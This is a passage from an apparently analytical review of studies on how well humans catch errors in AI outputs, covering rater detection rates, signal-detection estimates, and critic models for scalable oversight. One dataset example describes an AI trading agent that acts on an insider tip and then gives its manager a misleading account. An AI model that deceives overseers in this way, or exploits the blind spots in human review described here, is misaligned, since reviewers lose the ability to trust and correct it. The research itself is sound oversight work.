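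What people are looking for also affects what they notice. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of them didn't notice it, even though they looked directly at it for about a third of a second on average, which makes most of these misses recognition errors. Similarly, a rater whose instructions are all about tone and helpfulness could read a wrong date without noticing the error.

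Eye-tracking could mislead when a flaw in an AI output isn't visible on the page. A radiologist can spot a nodule from the image alone, but a rater can't tell a wrong phone number from a right one without looking it up. If a rater stared at the wrong number for ten seconds without checking it, the miss would wrongly count as a decision error under the radiologists' method. The method might suit flaws that a reader can see, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs or a faulty line of code. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked their programmers' gaze and found nothing in it that reliably predicted whether a person would catch a defect, but the measures they report cover how often and how far the eyes moved. To sort misses by the radiologists' method, they would have needed to measure how long participants looked at the faulty line.

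The radiology research also suggests that studies with planted flaws may overstate how many flaws people usually notice. Brunyé and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which untrained people searched images for targets. When targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%, detection fell from about 93% to 70%. In another study, readers missed more cancers when researchers mixed the same cases into an ordinary working day, where under 1% of cases were positive. People seem to give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. In the coding study, two-thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, so programmers who use a mostly reliable agent at work may well notice a smaller share of its bugs.

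### Experts who judged an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′ and c, which none of the results so far include. Its AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, vocabulary and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten such qualities without help. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had falsified some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the falsification.

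If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the 26 false scores that the researchers kept for analysis and to 10% of 80 correct ones. Since z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28,

d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

On the usual bell-curve assumptions, these experts could tell false scores from correct ones moderately well (d′ = 1.13) and needed fairly strong evidence before they objected. If they had leaned neither towards objecting nor towards accepting, they would have caught about 71% of the false scores and objected to about 29% of the correct ones. Dong and colleagues also calculated that a false score got less agreement than a correct one 77% of the time, close to the 79% that a d′ of 1.13 predicts. The 77% figure uses all five levels of agreement, so it doesn't depend on which levels count as an objection.

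Whether the experts were too lenient depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. There were about three correct scores for every false one, and at that ratio the criterion that gives the fewest errors is about 0.99. The experts objected slightly more readily than that. They made about 23 wrong calls for every 106 scores, and with a neutral criterion they would have made about 30. A neutral criterion would be better only if missing a false score is clearly worse than questioning a correct one, which may be so when the AI's scores are used for important decisions.

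The figures pool all 12 experts and may not describe any individual. Suppose six experts never objected to anything, while the other six objected to 88% of the false scores and 20% of the correct ones. The totals would still be 44% and 10%, but the six who objected would have a d′ of about 2.0, and nobody could tell whether the six who never objected had noticed anything.

The 44% figure may also differ from the share that experts noticed, because agreement is itself a kind of rating. An expert who thinks a video's pacing deserves a 3 might notice that the AI's 5 is generous but still choose "3" for agreement because they consider pacing a matter of taste. Experts objected to 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Larger errors are both easier to notice and harder to excuse, and the agreement ratings can't separate these two effects.

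A clearer case is a natural error in a video on cell division, whose narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI judge pointed this out, but in the first round all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one had commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Stricter marking would not have helped someone who lacked the knowledge to see the mistake.

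### Does leaving one's own score alone show reluctance?

Dong and colleagues also report a result that seems to show that experts are unwilling to penalise flaws. Experts changed their own score in 21% of cases where the AI's score was false and 17% of cases where it was correct. From this and the detection figures, the researchers conclude that experts often recognise bad AI outputs "without necessarily changing their own ratings".

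The observation is true, but it doesn't show reluctance. The experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. An expert who gave a video 2 for pacing, then saw a false 5 from the AI and disagreed with it, was usually right to leave the 2 alone. In the second round the expert was reviewing the AI's score, and penalised it by disagreeing. Of the changes that experts made after seeing a false score, Dong and colleagues count 17% as moves towards it and away from the reference score, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings.

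Leniency, if there was any, is more likely to show up among experts who neither objected to a false score nor adopted it. Experts kept their own score in 79% of these cases and objected in 44%, so in at least 35% they neither changed their score nor objected. Some had probably given the video a similar score and saw nothing to object to. Others may have given it a very different score and still not objected, which would be a sign of leniency. Dong and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so someone could count how many experts fell into each group.

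### Doctors who gave up the right answer

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an AI stops working properly. The 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. They had actually set its advice by hand to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and in none of the last ten. In those last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra hint that something had gone wrong.

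As the advice got worse, participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They overruled much of the bad advice, but by the end they would have done better without it.

Half the participants had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the final ten cases, where the AI was always wrong, these participants were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The researchers had expected committing first to protect participants, since people who have already formed a view should find it easier to spot a wrong recommendation. The first answers of those who committed early were no less accurate at the end of the session than at the beginning, but anyone who switched to the AI's answer in the final ten cases gave up a correct one.

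The participants' own correct answer was evidence against the AI, but they seem to have concluded that they were the ones who had made a mistake. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the session, even though those answers stayed as accurate as before. It would be odd to call this unwillingness to penalise. In a single case, their conclusion was reasonable. If a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds, believes the AI is right about 96%, and assumes their errors are unrelated, the doctor should put the odds at about 6 to 1 that the AI is right when they disagree.

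Over many cases, though, the disagreements should have revealed that the AI had got worse. The same doctor would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about two cases out of ten, and with an always-wrong AI in about eight. Participants who had committed to an answer first could have noticed the change by counting their disagreements. After the session, only 8 of those 24 said they had noticed the AI getting worse, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw its advice first.

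Those numbers are answers to a direct question. When the researchers first asked a more open question about the experience, only 6 of all 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said it had. The additional 12 are the closest the trial comes to identifying people who noticed a problem and did not report it. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, or not seen reporting it as their job. But the direct question may also have suggested the idea to them, and no group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so the trial can't show how many people would have said yes anyway.

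People's memories of their own checking are also poor. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. In experiments on "choice blindness", people have given reasons for choices they never made. If the participants' answers are nevertheless correct, 12 of them noticed the decline but didn't mention it until asked, and 30 never noticed it.

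## Studies that compare lists of errors with overall scores

The people in those studies mostly repaired code or decided whether to accept advice. Few of them gave an AI output an overall score, as most raters do. To explain overall scores, researchers can have people mark the errors in a set of outputs, collect scores for the same outputs, and estimate how many points each kind of error takes off the score.

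Hosking and colleagues did this with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which came from four AI models and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text. They marked whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, badly formatted, factually wrong or self-contradictory, whether it misrepresented the request, whether it refused a reasonable request, and whether it claimed opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted

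score = b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − w₁₀x₁₀

Each x is 1 if the markers found that type of error in the text and 0 if they didn't. Each w is the number of points that the error costs, and b is the expected score of a text with no marked errors. The researchers used Lasso regression, which picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

squared prediction error + α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀|)

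When α is above zero (here 0.01), any weight that doesn't improve the predictions enough ends up at exactly zero.

Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights, and four error types had a weight of zero. Scorers may still have taken those four into account, because Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more than those of common ones. In the form that most software uses, it reduces the weight of an error that occurs in a share q of the texts by roughly α ÷ [q(1 − q)] points. The markers found factual errors in about 6% of texts, which would reduce that weight by about 0.2 points. They found harmful content in about 0.3%, so even if harmful texts scored 3 points lower than the rest, the weight would probably have come out as zero. They found refusals in about 2%, which would reduce that weight by half a point, but it was still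 the largest.

### Why a low weight on false claims does not prove tolerance

Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores under-represent factual errors. Their regression can't show whether the scorers missed those errors or noticed them and didn't much mind, because different people marked the errors.

The scorers had less reason to notice errors than the markers did. The researchers paid the markers 60p for each pair of texts and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid the scorers 30p a pair and told them to imagine being a user of the chatbot.

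A regression weight is an average penalty, so it shrinks when few scorers notice the error. Suppose scorers take off 1.5 points for either a refusal or a false claim when they notice it. If every scorer notices the refusal, its weight is 1.5. If only one in five notices the false claim, its weight is 0.3. The regression then makes the refusal look five times as bad, even though scorers object equally to both.

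The example is invented, but refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. When several markers judged the same texts, their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of the ten types.

The markers' own mistakes also distort the weight and can make it too low or too high. If markers miss many false claims, the regression treats some inaccurate texts as accurate, which narrows the gap between the two sets of scores. But the false claims that markers catch are probably the blatant ones, which scorers are also most likely to catch, so the weight may be too high for false claims in general.

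### Confident answers and the errors in them

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how much crowdworkers missed. They had five models write 1,500 texts and used hidden instructions to make some of them cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Crowdworkers marked errors as before. The researchers also checked 300 texts themselves for each error type, as a reference. These are the shares of texts with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

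| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most factual errors in the assertive texts, but the crowdworkers counted the fewest there. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 21% of the errors in ordinary texts and 9% in assertive ones. Complicated language affected what they reported much less than assertiveness did.

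Individual crowdworkers probably noticed somewhat more errors than this. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of four markers. If they did the same here, an error that each marker had a 30% chance of spotting would have counted as found only about 22% of the time. On that assumption, a typical crowdworker noticed at most about 30% of factual errors in ordinary texts, 18% in assertive texts and 55% in cautious ones.

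These percentages are rough because 300 texts in five styles is only about 60 per style, so the researchers' 24.6% and 12.5% probably represent about 14 and 6 texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The totals don't show whether crowdworkers marked the right texts. A hesitant tone may have helped them find errors, or it may only have made them more willing to report errors, which would be a change in criterion and not in sensitivity.

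Still, the crowdworkers were asked directly whether the text was factually wrong, and answering yes did not penalise the text, so they had no obvious reason to deny an error they had found. The most likely explanation for most of the shortfall is that they never came to believe the error was there. If people whose job was to look up facts missed this many false claims, the people who only gave scores probably missed more, which alone could explain a low weight.

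The markers also gave each text an overall score after working through the error questions. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. This is consistent with people penalising errors once they notice them, but a general dislike of a text could produce the same pattern.

Checking for errors did not make people harsher overall. In the first experiment, the markers gave an average score of 3.59 and the other group gave 3.65. In the second, the markers gave higher scores, averaging 3.60 against 3.53. The questions seem to have changed which texts got low scores, but not how high the scores were overall.

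### When everyone can see the error

Scorers would penalise some false claims more than others even if they noticed all of them. In the image-description experiment in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, researchers made each description false by changing a single Chinese character. In half of the trials, the 25 participants saw the correct description next to the false one, so they could hardly miss the difference. They gave average scores of about 26 out of 100 when the error was the person's gender, 38 for the colour of the clothes, 51 for the person's age and 59 for the type of clothing.

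All four are factual errors under the definition in Hosking and colleagues' study, so they would share one weight. That weight would depend on which kinds of false claim were common. A low weight could therefore also mean that scorers noticed many false claims in the product descriptions and how-to guides but thought most of them trivial. The evidence on missed errors makes this less likely to be the main explanation, but can't rule it out.

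### The same person lists the errors and gives the verdict

Researchers can avoid the problem of separate groups by having the same person list the errors and give an overall judgement. Medical journals routinely ask their peer reviewers to do both. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious manuscript claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They had planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. Of the 262 reviewers, 203 sent back a review and 199 made a recommendation.

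| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

The reviewers who wanted to accept the manuscript had found fewer than two of the ten major errors on average (17.3%), while those who wanted to reject it had found almost four. Only 15 reviewers wanted to accept it, so the 17.3% is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval (11.3% to 23.4%) is well below the figures for the other two groups.

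This seems to be good evidence that reviewers approve bad work because they haven't noticed its flaws, although Baxt and colleagues could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. Reviewers have a reason to list every error they noticed when they've decided to reject a paper, but may leave a few out when they've decided to accept it. This could explain some of the gap between 17% and 39%.

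The reviewers who rejected the manuscript are therefore more informative. They were clearly willing to be harsh, and each extra error would have strengthened their case, yet they failed to mention 61% of the major errors. Some may have stopped once they had enough grounds for rejection, but leniency can't easily explain most of these omissions.

Some reviewers also seem to have tolerated errors. The 15 who recommended acceptance had reported about 26 major errors between them, so at least a few knew of a major error and still wanted to accept the paper. They may have thought the errors were easy to correct, or not recognised how serious they were.

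A harsh verdict doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed the worst flaw. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the manuscript's conclusions. About 65 reviewers did realise it, but 117 recommended rejection, so at least 50 rejected the manuscript without noticing its worst flaw.

Reviewers for another medical journal did about as badly. In a later experiment, described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors on average.

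*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for AI answers. Three annotators compared pairs of Russian-language answers to about 1,000 questions. They judged which answer was better on each of ten error types, including truthfulness and fluency, and which was better overall. The answers came from six models, which the researchers ranked in three ways. In two of the rankings, the model that came first overall also came first for truthfulness and for following the request. The top model overall did not come first for fluency in any of the three rankings.

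This is weak evidence that annotators value truthfulness when they have just been asked about it. It doesn't show how heavily they penalise false claims, because a model that follows requests well may also be more truthful, and six models are too few to separate the two effects. A better test would count how often annotators preferred an answer they had themselves judged less truthful.

### Translators who mark errors and then give a score

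Researchers who evaluate machine translation have collected error lists for years, and some also ask for an overall score. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), bilingual annotators highlighted each error in English-to-German translations, labelled it minor or major, and then scored the translation from 0 to 100.

These annotators penalised the errors they marked. The researchers calculated the weights that best predicted each annotator's score from that annotator's own marks, and a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. That is close to the 5 to 1 ratio that translation researchers were already using in their scoring formula.

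To check that annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues also replaced part of some translations with random words. One sentence, for example, ended in "squirrels tense". The random words lowered the average score from 79.5 to 52.6. Annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, but highlighted the random words in only 56%.

The 86% must include some annotators who overlooked the nonsense but happened to score that version lower anyway. If half of those who overlooked it did so, about 72% of annotators noticed the nonsense and marked it down. If none did, the figure would be 86%. Either way, many annotators seem to have lowered the score for an error they hadn't highlighted.

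This is the reverse of leniency, and it is a problem for any study that treats an error list as a record of what people noticed. People sometimes leave an error off the list to save effort, particularly when they can express the same complaint through the score. The penalty from people who noticed is easier to estimate. The average drop was 27 points, so if between 72% and 86% noticed, those who did took off between 31 and 37 points.

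### Finding an error and agreeing how bad it is

Kocmi and colleagues also had professionals use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a stricter system in which annotators label the type and severity of every error and a formula works out the score. The researchers compared these marks with an earlier set by other professionals, and had their own annotators repeat the job two months later. For every 100 errors that an annotator marked, the comparison came out as follows:

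| | Another annotator | The same annotator, two months later |
|---|---|---|
| No error marked in that place | 50 | 71 |
| Error marked, different severity | 26 | 12 |
| Error marked, same severity | 24 | 17 |

About two-thirds of the disagreement between annotators was over whether there was an error to mark, and about one-third was over its severity. When annotators disagreed with their own earlier work, about 85% of the disagreement was over whether there was an error and about 15% was over severity.

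The two sets of professional annotators also often disagreed about severity. When two annotators marked the same place, they chose the same severity 47% of the time. Both sets called 67% of their errors minor, so labelling at random at that rate would have produced 56% agreement. Most of the disagreement, however, was about which places to mark as errors. One set marked more than six times as many errors per passage as the other, and the two sets used different software.

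Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found a similar pattern in three rounds of marks on other translations. They measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two sets of marks match completely and 0 when they don't overlap. Agreement between annotators was 0.51 on where the errors were, 0.45 on major errors, 0.33 on minor errors and only 0.10 on which passages had no errors.

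For small errors, as in that last figure, it is hard to separate whether annotators noticed an error from how severe they thought it was. The passages were long, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest that annotators often disagreed about whether a subtle imperfection was an error. An annotator who sees an awkward phrase but thinks it too trivial to mark leaves it unmarked, just like one who never saw it.

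Serious errors are a better test, because fewer people would see one and decide it wasn't worth marking. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), expert linguists marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. On average, one expert found 47% of all the errors that another had marked, and 65% of the major ones. A major error counted as found whatever severity the other expert gave it, so disagreement about severity can't explain the missing 35%. The experts may sometimes have disagreed about whether the translation was wrong, but much of the gap is probably oversight.

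People with less training found fewer errors. Annotators who knew English well but had never trained as translators found 56% of the major errors when they compared two translations of a text, and 50% when they saw one at a time. Annotators from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, found 27%.

However, the WMT annotators were not marking at random, since experts had also marked 62% of the errors they reported. One expert confirmed only 44% of what another expert reported. A person who marks few errors but is usually right may have a high criterion for marking errors, or may be reading quickly and reporting only the most obvious ones. Popov and colleagues used a different marking procedure for their own annotators, which could also explain some of the difference.

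### A second look at the same translation

If annotators overlooked errors, a second look at the same text should turn up new ones, but if they left errors out because they thought them unimportant, they should leave them out again. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) returned texts to professional translators with errors already marked, sometimes by the same translator and sometimes by a colleague. The researchers didn't tell the translators whose marks they were. The translators could delete marks, change them or add more.

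When the translators reviewed their own earlier annotations, they marked 30 new errors for every 100 existing ones in Chinese-to-English texts and 41 in English-to-German texts. They also deleted 10 or 11 and changed the severity, type or position of 6 to 8. When they reviewed a colleague's annotations, they added 55 to 59 per 100, deleted 21 to 25 and changed 12 or 13. Professionals who had already searched a text for errors had therefore missed many things that they themselves would call errors.

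The marks added on the second look seem to have been mostly for real errors. After it, translators agreed more with others whose marks they had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese-to-English and from 0.34 to 0.39 for English-to-German. This would be unlikely if each translator had merely become fussier in their own way.

The low rate of changes is weaker evidence that the translators were content with their severity labels, because people tend to leave existing marks alone. Riley and colleagues tested this by planting false marks that labelled correct words as major errors. Translators left 13% of these untouched in the Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in the English-to-German ones. Most translators left far fewer, but one left 79%.

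## Experiments that point out the flaw or offer a second opinion

The translators in Riley and colleagues' study had to find the extra errors themselves. A more direct test is to point out a flaw to the rater and ask for a new score. If the rater had missed the flaw, the score should fall.

A lower score can mislead, though, because some people mark an output down in response to a complaint even when the complaint is wrong.

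### Would raters accept a false criticism?

Researchers can test whether raters judge criticisms on their merits by mixing in false ones, which complain about things the output got right. Suppose raters accept 85% of true criticisms. If they accept only 10% of false ones, most raters must be judging the criticisms on their merits. The 85% is much weaker evidence of that if they also accept 60% of false ones.

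A simple model turns this into an estimate. Some raters can judge the criticism, so they accept it if it is true and reject it if it is false. The others can't judge it, and accept true and false criticisms equally often. Then

share of raters who can judge = true criticisms accepted − false criticisms accepted

This gives 75% in the first case and 25% in the second.

The false criticisms have to be as specific and confident as the true ones. Telling raters that a current phone number is out of date is a fair test, but "this answer is poor" is too easy to dismiss. It also helps to include true but trivial criticisms. If raters deduct as much for a missing comma as for a wrong phone number, they are responding to the objection itself, and their new scores are weak evidence of how serious they think the flaw is.

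The false marks that Riley and colleagues planted were a control of this kind. The translators, professionals working in their own field, caught most of them, but people judging unfamiliar material would presumably let more through.

### The first critic models

Researchers at OpenAI ran two early experiments with criticisms written by AI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some of the extra flaws may have been minor ones that people working alone saw but didn't bother to write down. But for some of the summaries, the researchers had asked the writers to mislead the reader with a particular flaw. People found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. Because their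 task was to find flaws, those who didn't report the intended one had most likely missed it.

In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did something similar for code. Their critic model caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. A rater who noticed a serious error would be unlikely to call the answer flawless, so these raters probably missed the errors, though a few may have clicked the top score without much thought.

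The critic also invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but their reviews contained fewer invented ones, so they must have dismissed some of the false criticisms.

### Native speakers and the errors they had not marked

*JuICE* (2026) is a more recent test with subtler flaws. Its researchers had AI models write 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story treated the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, when Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. Two native speakers read each text, marked and explained any cultural or linguistic errors, and rated each one's severity as high, medium or low. Two AI models marked the same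 texts. The speakers then judged each other's marks and the models' marks, and the researchers kept an error only if both speakers ended up agreeing that it was one.

Speakers accepted between 84% and 93% of the errors that the models had flagged, depending on the model, the country and the language. These figures include errors that the speakers had already marked themselves, which were presumably easy to accept, so they don't measure how often people recognise an error they missed once somebody shows it to them.

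The final dataset contains about 7.1 agreed errors per text, but speakers had marked an average of 2.3 in the first round. Even if all of those marks were kept in the final dataset, speakers had first marked less than a third of the errors they later agreed were there. The figure is at most 55% for American texts and at most 18% for English texts about Bangladesh.

The speakers marked minor errors as well as serious ones. They rated about 27% of the errors they found as high in severity, 45% as medium and 28% as low. However, they didn't rate the severity of errors that only the models had flagged, so it is unknown how many of those were errors that a speaker noticed but thought too trivial to mark.

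*JuICE* also does not report planting any false flags, so speakers may sometimes have deferred to the models. They were clearly able to reject marks, since on average they rejected about 24% of each other's, but they rejected only about 11% of the models'. Deference to AI might explain the gap, but the models also concentrated on clearer errors, and people agree more easily about a clear error, such as a misspelling, than a subtle one. Subtle errors, which depend on tone, associations or context, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, against 39% for one model and 24% for the other.

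A rough check is to assume that the speakers would have accepted false flags as often as Riley and colleagues' translators left false marks alone, between 13% and 25% of the time. Subtracting that from an average acceptance rate of 89% suggests that the speakers could properly judge about 64% to 76% of the flags. They would then have recognised most of the accepted errors as errors when they saw them, and failures to notice would still explain most of the gap between 2.3 and 7.1.

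This kind of experiment can only reveal flaws that the critic finds. When the researchers tested newer models on the errors that people had found, none caught more than 48% of them.

### What the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% measures

In these experiments the AI criticised somebody else's work, but in practice an AI assistant may well make the same mistake as the AI that the person is checking. The largest recent study of this problem, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of several claims about a culture were true.

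For each question, three people answered alone, three with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three with help from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage raters from deferring to its top answer. Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it had high confidence in. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three raters.

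The researchers then compared the groups' answers with the answers that the models gave on their own. With Sonnet, the comparison came out as follows:

| | Raters alone | Raters helped by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right where Sonnet alone was right | 76% | 84% |
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, about 35% of the total, its help lowered raters' accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters gained nearly as many right answers on the easier questions as they lost on the others. With Gemini's help, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong, but rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall. Overall accuracy alone is therefore a misleading measure for oversight, because a human check is most useful where the AI is wrong.

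Shi and colleagues describe the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% as raters correcting fewer AI errors. But the raters who worked alone never saw an AI's answer. They gave their own answers, which happened to be right on some questions that the AI had got wrong. The study shows that AI help made people's mistakes more like the AI's. It doesn't show that people became less likely to spot an error in front of them.

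The two sets of raters may also have differed in other ways. The researchers collected data for each kind of help in a separate study on a recruitment site, and the available records do not show that they assigned people at random. Still, the falls with the two kinds of help are large and similar, so differences between the raters are unlikely to explain them entirely.

### Worse judgement or a higher threshold?

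AI help might have made raters worse at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, or it might have made them want more evidence before disagreeing with the AI. A rough way to tell is to count a rater group's answer as an objection whenever it differs from the model's. On a yes-or-no question, being right where the model is wrong is then a hit, and being wrong where the model is right is a false alarm.

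With Sonnet's help, hits fell from 36.7% to 20.6% and false alarms fell from about 24% to 16%. This lowered d′ from roughly 0.4 to 0.15 and raised the criterion c from about 0.5 to 0.9. With Gemini's help, hits fell from 36.2% to 21.8% and false alarms fell from about 22% to 11%. Here d′ stayed at a little over 0.4, while c rose from about 0.55 to 1.0. By these estimates, both kinds of help raised raters' threshold for departing from the AI's answer, but only Sonnet's made them worse at telling when to depart from it.

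These figures are weak evidence. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so a group could disagree with a wrong model and still be wrong, and the calculation counts that as going along with the model. The calculation also uses the answers that the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. In two of the datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. In one of those, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help, and worse advice must account for some of that drop.

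The robot plans are a cleaner case, because the only choice was to carry out the plan or refuse it. Raters alone correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2% when helped by Sonnet and 84.9% when helped by Gemini. Raters with help also wrongly refused fewer safe plans. A higher threshold for refusing would produce both changes, but whether judgement also got worse depends on how far the wrongful refusals fell. For instance, if raters alone had wrongly refused 20% of safe plans, those helped by Sonnet would have had to wrongly refuse no more than 11% to be as good at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

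A higher threshold doesn't have to mean that raters are unwilling to object, because an argument for the wrong answer may convince them that the AI is right. In one question, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip, then told its manager that it had considered the tip but had not acted on it directly. The dataset labels this message "not deceptive" because it disclosed the tip's role. All three people who worked alone agreed. Sonnet gave three other people an argument for each answer, and all three chose "deceptive". They were less confident than the first three, so they may have gone along with Sonnet despite having doubts, but that wouldn't mean they noticed that the answer was wrong.

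Hiding Sonnet's ranking didn't stop raters from following it. In the dataset on deceptive messages, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one. The wording may have revealed the ranking. In a different question, Sonnet described its top-ranked answer as "truthful" and introduced the correct alternative with "one could argue".

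### Evaluators who knew that the AI was usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people evaluated an AI's answers, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. Every question had two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's answer meant choosing the other one. Most participants knew little about the topics, which were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language).

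In the first study, 192 participants answered four questions each. For each question, they gave their best guess, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes, and answered again. GPT-3.5 had been asked the same questions directly beforehand and had got exactly three of each person's four right. Half the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before the discussion.

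Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the AI's 75%. When the AI's original answer was wrong, their final answer was right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). When the AI was right, they were right about 82% of the time, a figure inferred from the totals.

Even the 37.5% figure somewhat overstates how well participants did. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had argued for the correct answer after all. In another 12, participants had chosen the right answer by accident, known it already, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192, participants worked out the answer by questioning the AI, usually by catching it in a contradiction.

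The participants would have scored higher if they had deferred to the AI every time. They overruled 37.5% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.6. Because the AI gave three right answers for every wrong one and the participants were poor at telling them apart, the criterion that gives the fewest errors is about 1.8, so strict that a person would almost never overrule the AI. Urging the participants to be more sceptical would have lowered their overall accuracy, though they would have caught more of the AI's mistakes. To improve on both, they needed a better way to find out which answers were wrong.

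Arguments for both sides may have provided a second opinion. Participants who read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate where the AI was wrong. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss of accuracy where the AI was right. If both groups did equally well on those questions, the overall scores imply that the two-sided arguments raised accuracy where the AI was wrong from about 30% to about 46%. If participants had simply become readier to object, they would also have rejected more right answers, so this looks like better judgement.

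The researchers didn't find the overall benefit they had predicted, and the benefit on wrong answers is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers, perhaps because the other participants trusted the AI more confidently and it was usually right.

This result and Shi and colleagues' could both be right, even though in their study Sonnet also argued for more than one answer and raters did worse on the questions it got wrong. Shi and colleagues' comparison group had no AI, while Recchia and colleagues' could talk to an AI that was free to argue for its own answer. Hearing the other side may undo some of the influence of a mistaken AI and still leave people worse off than if they had never consulted it. The arguments also differed, because GPT-3.5 had instructions to argue for each answer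 in turn, whereas Sonnet's arguments sometimes showed which answer it favoured.

### Twenty minutes of research

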